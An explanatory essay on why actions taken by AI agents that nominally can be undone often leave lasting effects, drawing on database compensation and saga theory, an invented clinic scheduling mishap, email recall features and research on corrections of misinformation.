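# Hidden irreversibility in AI agent actions that can nominally be undone

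## What does it mean to undo something an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on things outside itself. It edits files, changes database records, books travel and sends messages. It takes each action through a tool call, a single request to another program or service, such as one to mark an appointment as cancelled. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) reserve the word "agent" for systems whose multi-step plans have observable side effects, which excludes chatbots that only return text. People want to undo those side effects after a mistake.

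Many tools offer an undo, but it may run without an error and still leave lasting effects. A customer may have already read the message, a program may have acted on the changed record, or the undo may have removed a colleague's work along with the mistake. Hidden irreversibility refers to these effects.

Most people know undo from word processors. Jim Gray, a database researcher, explained in an interview with the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that it works so well there because the program keeps a journal of every change together with the old values, the changes happen one after another, and all of them are reversible. Drilling a hole in a piece of metal isn't reversible, and neither are many of the things agents do.

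### Going back, and making up for it

There are two ways to repair a mistaken action. A rollback returns a system, or part of it, to a previously saved state, called a checkpoint. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund or a correction, that makes up for the old one without restoring the exact earlier state.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a simple rollback feature. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the software backs up each file before the agent's editing tools change it, and every user prompt that starts a turn becomes a restore point. Rewinding to a restore point deletes the files the agent has created since then and restores the old content of the files it modified. It does not change the conversation. Anthropic warns that checkpoints do not track files the agent changed by running a shell command, a limit that is easy to miss.

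Zhai and colleagues explain the general difficulty by dividing an agent's state into two parts. The first is its context and accumulated information, which are data that software can always roll back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the outside world, which software can only partly roll back, depending on what the agent did there. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, pairs every return to a checkpoint with compensation, because the return resets state but doesn't reverse external effects.

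Compensation is much older than agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described the database transaction, a group of changes of which either all happen or none do. If a transaction aborts partway, its effects are not visible to other transactions, so the database can restore the old values. Once it commits, only further transactions can alter what it did. Gray called these compensating transactions and gave the example of an underpaid worker, who gets a second payment. Accountants had worked this way for centuries, correcting an error by adding an entry and never altering the existing ones. Gray also identified a class of "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, that no one can undo.

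The theory that agent researchers now borrow comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which deals with database transactions that take hours or days. To hide a transaction's unfinished changes, the database usually locks everything the transaction touches, and everyone else has to wait. *SAGAS* proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, called a saga. Each short transaction commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. Each also has a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete, or the steps up to some Tj run and then their compensating transactions run in reverse order, from Cj to C1.

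The drawback is that other people can see and use the results of a step that the saga may later undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem use an airline reservation to show why restoring the old value would then be wrong. Suppose a flight has 50 reservations, the saga adds one, and seven other customers book before the saga fails, bringing the count to 58. Restoring the count to 50 would erase the other customers' seven bookings, so the compensation has to subtract one and leave 57. This undoes the step "from a semantic point of view", in the paper's phrase, but does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggest following a letter already in the post with a second one that explains the problem, and sending the bank a stop-payment message for a printed check, but they suggest no way to compensate for a missile.

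In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) write that compensation guarantees a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one the database would have reached if the original transaction had never taken place.

### Four classes of action

Recent work on agents sorts actions by which of these repairs is available. Zhai and colleagues needed such a scheme because they study users who change their minds while the agent is halfway through a task. Their scheme, which they trace to sagas, has four classes, and most other schemes resemble it.

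| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Exactly reversible | A second action restores the exact earlier state | Setting a flag, then clearing it |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data |

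A single trip can include both bookings that can be undone and bookings that can't. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but it can't recover the money spent on the flight, which is non-refundable.

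Zhai and colleagues call the read-only class "idempotent", but "read-only" is the better name. In its usual sense, an idempotent request has no further effect when repeated in identical form. Many such requests still change something the first time. Cancelling an appointment has an effect, for example, but cancelling it again does not. Trofimov and Novikov use deletion to make the same point. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has separate labels for read-only and idempotent tools.

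Papers differ in how many classes they use to sort agent actions by reversibility. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical screens, uses three and gives an unsubmitted checkbox as its model of a reversible action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve, graded by consequence as well as reversibility, and includes "partially reversible" acts such as a trade within its cancellation window. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five, adding a class between compensable and irreversible for actions whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort.

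A disagreement about email is more telling than the count. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* treats an erroneous notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Neither side disputes that the recipient has read the first email and will probably read the second. They differ on whether what the recipient now knows counts as an effect that still needs undoing. A scheme's designers have to settle that question before anyone can ask whether its labels can be assigned in advance.

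Zhai and colleagues define the exactly reversible class, which looks safest, as exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, meaning that performing an action and then its inverse gives the same result as doing nothing. In this formula, the inverse immediately follows the action. That fairly describes an agent working alone on a draft. In a shared system, however, there is always an interval between the two, and the airline's seven extra customers booked during that interval.

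### The record, the system and the world

"Undone" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the record has its old value, such as when a flag is clear again or a file has its earlier text. It can mean that the whole system is back in its old state, including the parts nobody was looking at. Or it can mean that the world is as if the action had not happened. Database theory has a formal test for this third meaning, called soundness.

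An undo that restores the record does not always restore the whole system. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on Git, the version-control program, by committing a change and then applying the documented undo. In ordinary cases, everything they measured came back. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and the branch but not Git's markers of the pending merge. They also found a harmless case in SQLite databases, where creating and then deleting a certain kind of table leaves an empty internal table behind.

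Undoing an action's effects on the outside world is harder than restoring the system, because the backup doesn't include the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov call the basic pattern phantom compensation. An agent sends an offer, a supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal succeeds fully, but no compensating action available to the agent can undo what the supplier did.

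Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration concern both the system and parties outside it. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, and the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help. In addition, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state, which a vendor can't ensure by adding an undo button. Hidden irreversibility arises when a record has its old value back but the action's effects outside the system remain.

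### An invented morning at a clinic

Suppose a scheduling agent misreads an instruction at 09:00 and cancels 40 clinic appointments. At 09:20 an administrator restores the whole database from a snapshot taken at 09:00, just before the cancellations. The restore finishes without an error.

In those twenty minutes, the clinic's messaging service sent 40 cancellation texts, and six of the patients booked appointments elsewhere. A waiting-list program gave 9 of the free slots to other people and sent them confirmations. Meanwhile, a receptionist dealing with different patients entered 3 allergy notes.

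The restored appointment table matches the snapshot exactly, with the right names and times for all 40 appointments, but the 3 allergy notes are gone. Nine slots are also double-booked. Each has one patient in the table and another person holding a confirmation for a booking that the restore deleted, so the staff at the desk cannot see the clash coming. Six patients will not come, though their slots appear full. The other 34 still have a text telling them to stay at home, and whether they turn up depends on whether someone thinks to send another.

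Unlike the rest of the damage, the loss of the notes came from the restore, which removed them because it returned the entire system to its old state. The agent never touched them. Resetting only the 40 appointment records would have done less harm. The notes would have survived, and the reset would have conflicted with the 9 new bookings, revealing the problem while there was still time to telephone people.

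A cancellation like this could easily be labeled reversible. Zhai and colleagues, for example, list setting and clearing a flag as an exactly reversible action. The cancellation fails Waghmare and Sufi's conditions because patients saw it and acted. But their current convention classifies a change with incidental notifications by whether the change itself is recoverable, so the automatic texts might not count against it. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would assign a higher class, so the clinic's classification depends on which convention the reviewer uses.

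### If nothing is strictly reversible

One objection is that every action leaves some trace, even if only a line in a log or a little heat from a processor, so no action is strictly reversible and the classes describe nothing real.

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) is about impact measures, which are attempts to stop an AI system from causing large side effects by penalising changes that are hard to reverse. In its thought experiment, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at the front. The balance of salts in the bucket differs slightly from that in the pool. The robot's quickest route is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in on the way.

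In Armstrong's example, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a pool. Whether it can reverse this depends on what people care about, even though the physical event is the same each time. If they want only roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If the water was carefully balanced for an industrial purpose and they care about the exact balance of salts, reversal takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died and they care about the particular molecules, reversal is impossible. The robot can't avoid the problem by always going around the bucket, because almost any action does irreparable damage according to some possible set of preferences, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move.

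Donald Hobson disagreed in a comment under Armstrong's post, proposing that consequences could determine which spills matter without any appeal to human values. For example, if the wrong salts would make a reactor explode, the explosion marks the spill as significant. This works for the industrial bucket but not in the widow's case, where nothing explodes, so Armstrong's view seems stronger. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on such measures, reached much the same conclusion on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that a useful measure probably can't be independent of what humans value.

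Reversibility is still a useful idea. *Reversibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a glass knocked onto its side is easier to put right than one knocked off the table, even if neither event can be erased from history. But the bucket example shows that we can't judge whether an action has been undone without considering the people affected. Something always remains after an agent's action and its undo, so the useful question is which of the remaining effects matter, and to whom. SQLite's empty table matters to no one. For the clinic's administrator, the nine double bookings may mean a morning of apologetic phone calls, while a patient with a penicillin allergy has much more at stake in one of the three missing notes.

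Both definitions of compensation let the side that made the mistake decide whether the repair is good enough. Zhai and colleagues require the repaired state to be acceptable under the user's new specification. Waghmare and Sufi require the principal, the actor whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment, to accept any remaining difference. The six patients who booked elsewhere and the nine people holding confirmations are neither users nor principals, so neither definition requires asking them.

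## When does an undo remove every effect, and when only some?

Restoring a record's old value is enough to undo an action if nobody reads the record between the action and the undo. If somebody reads the changed record first, restoring the old value may not be enough. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, by Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, addresses this second case and gives an exact test for whether an undo has removed every effect of an action or only some.

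In the paper's notation, T is the transaction that someone wants to undo. T becomes externalised once another transaction reads something T wrote. These readers are T's dependents, and together they form the set dep(T). CT is the compensating transaction, which always runs after T and often after the dependents too. In the clinic, T is the batch of cancellations, and the waiting-list program belongs to dep(T).

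A database could undo the dependents too, along with anything that read their results. CT is meant to avoid that by removing T's effects while leaving the dependents' work in place and the database consistent. How much it should remove can be a matter of policy. For example, when a customer returns goods, the sale may already have triggered an order for replacement stock and put the customer on a mailing list. Korth and colleagues let the shop decide whether the refund also cancels the order or takes the customer off the list.

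### A comparison with something that never happened

Korth and colleagues test CT by comparing what happened with a hypothetical run in which T and CT never took place and the dependents ran alone. They don't compare the database after CT with the database before T, because every undo that correctly preserved other people's bookings would fail that test.

The actual history, which contains T, its dependents and CT, is sound if it leaves the database in the same state as some history of the dependents alone, starting from the same initial state. After a sound undo, the database is therefore in a state it could have reached if the action had never happened and only its dependents had run. In that alternative history, the dependents may run in a different order, and different ones may succeed.

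Someone therefore has to work out what the dependents would have done without T. A log of their reads and writes isn't enough, because it records only what they did after seeing T's changes, and they might have acted differently had they seen other values. So the model includes the dependents' programs, with their if-statements and private variables. It also treats a read as an update, because a program that reads a seat count copies it into a private variable. The airline example below depends on treating reads this way.

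Sometimes Y doesn't exist. Suppose T adds a flight to the timetable and a dependent books a seat on it. Without T there is no flight to book, so the dependent could not have run. The paper gives such cases an undefined final state that equals no other state, so no undo of T can be sound.

If CT runs immediately after T, with no reads in between, the two together must change nothing, which is the same condition Zhai and colleagues use for an exactly reversible action. No other transaction may read CT's partial results. If the dependents established a desirable condition that also held before T, CT must preserve it.

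Meeting even the requirement that T and CT cancel out takes care. Nine years later, Even and Spelt, in *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, used a theorem prover to check undo methods for a program that edits linked documents. One method adds a link to a node's set of links. If the link is already there, adding it changes nothing, and an undo that removed it would delete a link that was there before the operation. Their version of the method reports whether it changed anything, and the undo acts only if it did. They complain that the literature often writes a compensation as just a⁻¹, which ignores the operation's parameters, results and side effects.

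### When the order doesn't matter

Gray noticed in 1981 that if a number only ever changes by addition and subtraction, and the log records the amount of each change instead of the old and new values, then one change can be undone without disturbing the others. IMS Fast Path, a database product of the time, already relied on the fact that additions and subtractions commute. Gray added that "no one knows how far this trick can be generalized."

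Korth, Levy and Silberschatz generalised it. Two operations commute if performing them in either order gives the same result from every starting state. Adding 3 to a number and subtracting 5 from it commute, but adding 3 and setting the number to zero do not. By their Theorem 1, the history is sound if every operation of the dependents commutes with every operation of the compensating transaction (CT).

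Because the order makes no difference, we can move CT's operations back past everything the dependents did, until CT comes directly after T. There the two cancel out, and only the dependents' operations remain. Even and Spelt illustrate a similar rearrangement with a history of four steps followed by an undo of step 2. If steps 3 and 4 are independent of step 2, they can move ahead of it, which leaves step 2 right next to its undo. The rearrangement only proves that the outcome would be the same, and nobody reruns the operations.

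*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* illustrates the theorem with a transaction that adds 2 to a number *a*, a dependent transaction that adds another number *b* to *a*, and a compensation that subtracts 2 from *a*. Suppose *a* starts at 10 and *b* is 4.

| Step | Value of *a* in the actual history | Value of *a* with the dependent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
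| T adds 2 | 12 | did not run |
| The dependent adds *b*, which is 4 | 16 | 14 |
| CT subtracts 2 | 14 | did not run |

Both columns end at 14, so the undo is sound. Restoring *a* to its old value of 10 would have erased the 4 that the dependent had added. The dependent used the value T had changed only to add to it, and it kept no copy of that value and based no decision on it. It would have added 4 whatever *a* had been.

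### The party of three

The paper's airline example starts with a flight that has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. The database also records 10 past rejections. For each request, a booking program adds the requested seats to the reserved count if they fit, and otherwise adds 1 to the rejection count.

Transaction T reserves 5 seats, which fills the plane. A dependent transaction then requests 3 seats, and the program refuses the request. The first customer later cancels, and the compensating transaction CT subtracts 5 from the number of reserved seats.

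| Point in the history | Reserved seats | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| After T reserves 5 | 100 | 10 |
| After the request for 3 fails | 100 | 11 |
| After CT cancels T's 5 | 95 | 11 |
| Dependent alone, without T or CT | 98 | 10 |

CT correctly frees every seat that T took and returns the reserved count to exactly 95. But the party of three still has no seats, even though the plane has five empty ones. The history is unsound because the dependent transaction, run alone, would have left 98 reserved seats and 10 rejections.

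Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because one of the dependent's operations fails its condition. The dependent's only change to the database was to add 1 to the number of rejections, which commutes with subtracting 5 from the reserved seats. But the dependent also read the reserved count, and the model treats a read as an operation. A program that copies the count before CT gets 100, and one that copies it after CT gets 95, so the read doesn't commute with CT.

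Korth and colleagues describe the result as unsound but "intuitively acceptable". It is acceptable to the airline, which hasn't overbooked the flight and can sell the five seats again. The count of 11 rejections is also accurate, because the program did turn away 11 requests. The result is less acceptable to the would-be passengers who missed out on seats because of a booking that was later undone. The only sign of this in the database is a rejection counter that is one higher than it would have been without that booking.

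The paper also mentions a more generous compensation, in which a cancellation moves people from a waiting list to the confirmed list. That would help the party of three if the airline had kept their names, but this database keeps only a count of rejections. The party may also have bought tickets from another airline before the cancellation.

The same programs give a sound result on an emptier plane. With 90 seats reserved at the start, T brings the count to 95, the dependent's 3 bring it to 98, and CT brings it down to 93, which is where the dependent alone would have left it. The outcome is sound whenever the starting count is 92 or lower, and unsound at 93, 94 or 95. From 96 upwards, T itself doesn't fit. So the booking system alone doesn't determine whether cancelling a booking is a sound undo. It also depends on how full the plane is and on who asks for seats before the cancellation,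 and nobody knows who will ask for seats at the time T makes its booking.

### Copying a value and deciding on it

A dependent can prevent an undo from removing every effect even if it contains no if-statement. In another of the paper's examples, T adds 1 to *a*, the dependent copies *a* and sets *b* to the copy plus 10, and CT subtracts the 1 from *a*. If *a* starts at 0, *b* ends at 11 instead of 10. This error is easy to repair, because anyone who knows the formula can see that *b* is too high by the 1 that T added.

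The problem is much worse when the dependent makes a decision based on what it read. Suppose a dependent copies *a*, then subtracts 2 from *b* if the copy is at least 5 and subtracts 10 if not. (The paper's version first checks that *b* is large enough.) Let *a* start at 4 and *b* at 15. T adds 1 to *a*, so the dependent reads 5 and leaves *b* at 13. Without T, it would have read 4 and left *b* at 5. CT returns *a* to 4 and doesn't touch *b*. T changed the value the dependent read by 1 and the final value of *b* by 8, but if *a* had started at 7, T would not have affected *b* at all. To correct *b*, CT would need the dependent's program and the value it read, and would have to work out what the other branch would have done.

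If a later action depends on T, the action being undone, but only adds a number, arithmetic can separate its effect from T's. If the later action used what it read to decide what to do, arithmetic on T's changes can't recover the decision it would have made without T.

Korth and colleagues knew that soundness is demanding, and much of their paper concerns weaker versions, in which the final state only has to share some chosen property with the state the dependents alone would have produced. In the example above, the property is that *b* isn't negative, so both 13 and 5 pass. In a similar example, *b* starts at 15 and T takes out 10. The dependent takes out 10 only if *b* is more than 10, so it does nothing when it reads 5. CT then puts T's 10 back, and *b* ends at 15, where the dependent alone would have left 5. That passes too, although the dependent's intended withdrawal never took place.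 This kind of guarantee may be enough for someone responsible for keeping a database consistent, but it offers little to whoever was counting on the withdrawal.

Even the weaker versions have severe conditions. Two of the paper's theorems about them allow no branches in the dependents' programs. Another allows branches but requires that running CT before the dependents would give a suitably similar result from every starting state. The authors concede that many transactions in practical systems meet none of these conditions. They advise showing uncommitted data only to transactions that qualify and making the rest wait.

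Neither people nor AI agents meet this condition for a complete undo. A patient who reads that her appointment is cancelled decides whether to call the clinic, book elsewhere or go back to work, rather than adding a number to a total. An AI agent reads the result of a tool call into its context, where it can influence every later choice in the task.

Trofimov and Novikov describe a case in which one branch of an agent's work reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations that name the room. The agent then abandons the first branch and cancels the reservation. They call this contaminated speculation and compare it to a dirty read, the database term for reading uncommitted data that a rollback later removes. In their analysis, the harm doesn't depend on whether the invitations are reversible. Even if the reservation is cancelled perfectly, the invitations will still send people to a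 room that someone else may have booked.

The hypothetical history Y is also hard to determine for dependents like these. A language model can act differently on the same input, and soundness requires only that some run of the dependents could have ended in the same state. An undo might therefore pass because the agent might have sent odd invitations anyway, so the test may be too lenient for language models. When the dependent is a person, such as a patient, nobody can compute whether an undo is sound, because nobody can rerun the morning to see what else would have happened. Soundness is still a good description of what a complete undo would achieve.

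One response is to refuse the undo. *Mnemosyne* specifies that the system rejects a compensation if a record still in force would then depend on one that isn't. If the system had recorded the link between the invitations and the room, it would not let the agent cancel the room while the invitations stood. This keeps the records coherent, but the unwanted room stays booked until someone deals with the invitations. The rule doesn't cover dependents that the system has no record of.

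### Why databases hide unfinished work

Undoing one transaction can force others that relied on it to be undone too. Ordinary databases seldom have this problem with unfinished transactions, because they don't let other transactions read their changes. Colombo and Pace (2011), in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, give an example of what could happen otherwise. One transfer pays 100 euros into an account, and a second moves 90 euros from that account to another. If the first transfer fails and the account doesn't hold enough without it, the second has to fail too, along with anything that relied on the 90 euros. This is called a cascading abort, and it can spread without limit.

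An undo can also be impossible to complete because, as Gray pointed out, a second transaction that read the first one's value may already have committed, and a committed transaction can't abort. The standard remedy is to let transactions read only committed data. University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts*, a short teaching page, gives a safe history in which transaction 1 writes a value and commits before transaction 2 reads it, and an unsafe one in which transaction 2 reads the value before transaction 1 aborts.

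An early alternative was to track all the dependents. Charles Davies and Lawrence Bjork designed a system that, like a general ledger, would keep every value an item had ever had and the chain of transactions that had relied on each value. When someone found an error, the system could pass the correction along the chain. Gray reports that the bookkeeping and expected poor performance deterred most people, and that Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

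Hiding a transaction's writes until it commits makes undo easier because no other transaction can depend on them yet. Until then, restoring the old values fully undoes the transaction. After the commit, anyone may read what it wrote, so hiding no longer helps. Colombo and Pace explain that the database also discards the transaction's save points once it commits, losing the information it would need to go back.

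Korth and colleagues call a transaction "committed erroneously" when nothing within the system showed a problem with it, but someone later discovers outside reasons why it should not have gone ahead. The clinic's 40 cancellations are like this. Each was a valid change, and the messaging service and the waiting-list program followed the rule of reading only committed data. The cancellations might have become final within a fraction of a second, but a person took twenty minutes to notice that they were wrong.

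For short transactions, it is sometimes feasible to delay the commit until someone has checked the work. But Gray was already worried about work such as travel bookings and insurance, where a transaction may last for days or weeks. He proposed holding locks only while the transaction is making changes and letting others see its results before it finishes, an approach that sagas later shared. Similarly, when an agent works through a long task one tool call at a time, most of what it does is visible to others well before the task is finished.

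### Output that can't be called back

A database can control who reads its records, but not who reads a printed page. The same difficulty arises in distributed systems, where many programs, called processes, work together by sending messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how such systems recover from crashes. Each process saves checkpoints. If one crashes and goes back to a point before it sent a message, the process that received the message has to go back too, or the system would contain a message that was received but never sent. One rollback can force another until, in the worst case, every process is back at the beginning. The system then loses all the work done so far, but it can still recover because every process has an earlier state to return to.

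Rolling back a computer doesn't roll back the outside world. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore model the outside world as a special process that never fails and can never roll back. Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal of 100 euros, the machine pays out, and the computer crashes before saving the change. It restarts from a checkpoint at which the account still holds the 100 euros, so the customer has the money both in cash and in the account.

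To avoid sending output that a later rollback would contradict, the system must first make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the output, whatever fails afterwards. This is the output commit problem, which the survey credits to Strom and Yemini (1985).

Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes one solution. Inside the system, a process may act on a message before the system saves it to permanent storage, which keeps processing fast. Each message carries a list of the latest message it depends on at every other process. After a crash, the processes use these lists to find which work to undo. A message to the outside has to wait until the system has logged every message that led to it. This rule covers even a simple acknowledgement to a terminal, and according to the patent, the wait may cause delays and timeouts. Elnozahy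 and colleagues measure the overhead of such methods by how long each output has to wait and how much the extra work slows the system.

Gray had reached a similar rule for databases. *The Transaction Concept* divides actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions can and must be undone if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as dispensing cash, moving an airplane's wings or committing a transaction, are irreversible. The system has to put off real actions until the transaction commits. Until then it only records the planned actions, numbering each one so that a restart partway through doesn't dispense the cash twice. Gray illustrated the limits of undoing with Theseus, who could follow his string back out of the Labyrinth but couldn't undo killing the Minotaur.

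Korth and colleagues leave real actions, such as dispensing cash, out of their theory for simplicity. Their test for soundness compares only the contents of a database and the private variables of programs, so a history can pass even if a customer has already left with the cash.

Systems of AI agents can have the same gap. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models several language-model agents that share a data store. An agent's changes to the store appear all at once, when its operation commits. Its emails and payments go out one by one while the operation is still running, and aborting the commit can't retract them. If an agent emailed a customer to confirm a change and then failed before committing it, the store would have no trace of the change, but the customer would still have the confirmation.

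Holding such messages until the commit would fix that problem, but it would not have helped the clinic. The output commit rule protects against a system losing the record of what it sent, not against sending a message that was a bad idea. An agent could log everything, commit the 40 cancellations properly and only then release the 40 texts, all of them wrong. A system guarding against a crash can stop waiting once the log is safely on disk, but a misread instruction has no such definite moment, since someone may spot the error in a minute or in a month.

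Some tasks don't allow waiting at all. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent can't find out how the other side will react to an offer without sending it.

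## What remains when people have already acted on it?

Before anyone undoes a mistaken message, a reader may believe it, make a decision because of it, or tell someone else. Within minutes, one of the clinic's patients could believe her appointment was cancelled, book with another practice, as six of the patients did, and tell her sister not to drive her in.

A correction can change the patient's belief, though often not completely. It can give her a reason to reverse her decision, but she has to do that herself, and by then the other practice may charge for a late cancellation. Her sister won't hear about the correction unless the patient passes it on, because the clinic doesn't know that the sister was involved.

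Restoring the appointment table does none of this, since it sends nothing to anyone. In *Remediation*, an essay on what to do after an AI agent goes wrong, Vanlightly uses email to show the limits of undo. Once the wrong person has read a message, nobody can make them unread it. Email providers nevertheless offer two features that look like an undo.

### Holding an email back and taking one back

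Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying the message. After the user clicks "Send", Gmail waits for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on a setting described in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, and clicking "Undo" in that time stops the message from leaving. The undo is complete because nobody has read the message yet. University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail can't recall a message once it has gone. The delay is a simple form of staging, which means holding an effect back until someone has checked it. It only helps if someone notices the mistake within 30 seconds, so it would not have helped the clinic's administrator, who took twenty minutes.

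Message Recall in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, works on messages that have already arrived. When the sender recalls a message, the service tries to delete it from each recipient's mailbox and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains which copies the service can delete.

| Copy of the message | Can recall delete it? |
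|---|---|
| Unread, in a colleague's mailbox | Yes |
| Already read, in a colleague's mailbox | Yes, unless an administrator has turned this off |
| Forwarded automatically to another mailbox in the organisation | Yes, unless an inbox rule did the forwarding |
| Forwarded by hand | No |
| Forwarded automatically outside the organisation | No |
| Kept under a legal hold | No, a copy stays available for legal searches |

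For years, senders also couldn't recall a message sent directly to another organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that this would become possible from mid-August 2026, but the feature is off by default. It works only if the recipient's organisation turns it on and adds the sender's organisation to its list of trusted organisations.

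Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), which introduced the current version of message recall, reports an average success rate of over 90 percent, compared with 40 percent for the old version. Part of the improvement comes from deleting messages that the recipient has already read. The old version couldn't do this, so those recalls counted as failures. They now count as successes, although the recipient still knows what was in the message. In a reply to a customer, Microsoft wrote that it handles millions of recalls a day and that 98 percent succeed. None of these figures shows how many people had read the message before it was recalled. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) warns that even after a successful recall, the recipient may already have read or printed the message.

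Exchange Online's message recall at first deleted messages without telling recipients. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) reports that this confused some people who had read a message and then found it gone. Administrators can now turn on notices, either for all recalled messages or only for those already read, but the notices are off by default. Without a notice, a reader who believed the message has no sign that anything was wrong with it and can no longer check what it said. The sender can replace the message with a new one, which at least gives the reader a correction. If an agent has sent a false statement, silently recalling it could leave readers worse off than leaving it in place and sending a correction.

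### What a correction does to a belief

Even a clear correction may not fully work. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes the continued influence effect, in which information still affects people's memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction.

The standard experiment uses an invented news story about an event such as a warehouse fire. As *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* explains, participants read the story as 10 to 15 statements, one after another. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one corrects it. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. For comparison, some people read the claim without the correction, and others never read the claim.

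Misinformation experiments can include people who never read the false claim, a comparison the clinic lacks because nobody can rerun a patient's morning. If a correction fully undid the claim, people who read both would answer like those who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction*, a correction typically reduces reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. Some reliance can remain even when participants remember the correction, or when experimenters have warned them beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

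*The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises one explanation of this effect, the Knowledge Revision Theory. People store what they read whether or not it is correct, and later cues can bring it back to mind even if it is wrong or irrelevant. A correction adds a second memory that has to compete with the first. Collaboration can weaken the effect, as the paper's title indicates.

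*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment with about 600 people which suggests that a correction can also lose much of its effect over time. The experiment measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. The effect of a correction was 0.49 when participants were questioned immediately but only 0.07 after a delay. The effect of misinformation also fell, from 0.43 to 0.15. These figures don't measure how much of the original belief remained, because the experiment included corrections of claims that participants hadn't seen.

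*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected, but positive misinformation did not. Corrections reduced the influence of both by about the same amount, but the negative messages had initially changed people's attitudes more, so some of their influence remained.

Reading about a fictional fire is very different from getting a text about one's own appointment. A patient has good reason to pay attention when the clinic says her appointment is on after all, and the message is hard to misunderstand. The experiments are probably a better guide to cases where an agent wrongly explains why something went wrong or makes a false accusation, because readers use such claims to interpret what they learn next.

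### An undo with an explanation

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store that tells users when an undo has changed something they had already seen. They designed it for mail server operators. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and notices the next day. She returns the whole store to its state before the mistake and repairs the filter. The program then replays the mail deliveries and the users' actions from a log, with the repaired filter in place.

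The replay may change what users see. For example, a message that someone read yesterday may now be missing because the repaired filter blocked it. To detect this, the program records what it originally showed each user, usually as a hash (a short fingerprint of the content), and compares that record with what the replay produces. It does not report changes to messages that no one had seen, since such changes are usually the purpose of the repair.

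Brown and Patterson decided which other changes people would tolerate by considering what email users were already used to. Email can arrive late or out of order even without an undo, so they allowed the same during a replay. But users don't expect the contents of their mailboxes to change without warning, so the program counts it as an inconsistency if a message or folder the user saw is now missing or altered, or if a command that had changed something now fails. It ignores new messages and changes in order, because the user's email program typically sorts the inbox anyway.

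For most inconsistencies, the program puts a message in the user's mailbox that apologises and explains what changed and why. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept this because many mail filters already replaced suspected viruses and spam with an explanatory note. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test it on people. Their experiments measured only the system's speed and storage needs.

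The program also has to deal with decisions that users made because of what they saw. For example, a user who deleted a message after reading it might have kept it if it had contained the corrected text. The program can't determine this, so it looks for later actions that don't commute with the one whose output changed. It typically cancels any such action that would destroy or overwrite something, then notifies the user, who can decide again. Korth and colleagues also used commutativity to test whether an undo is sound.

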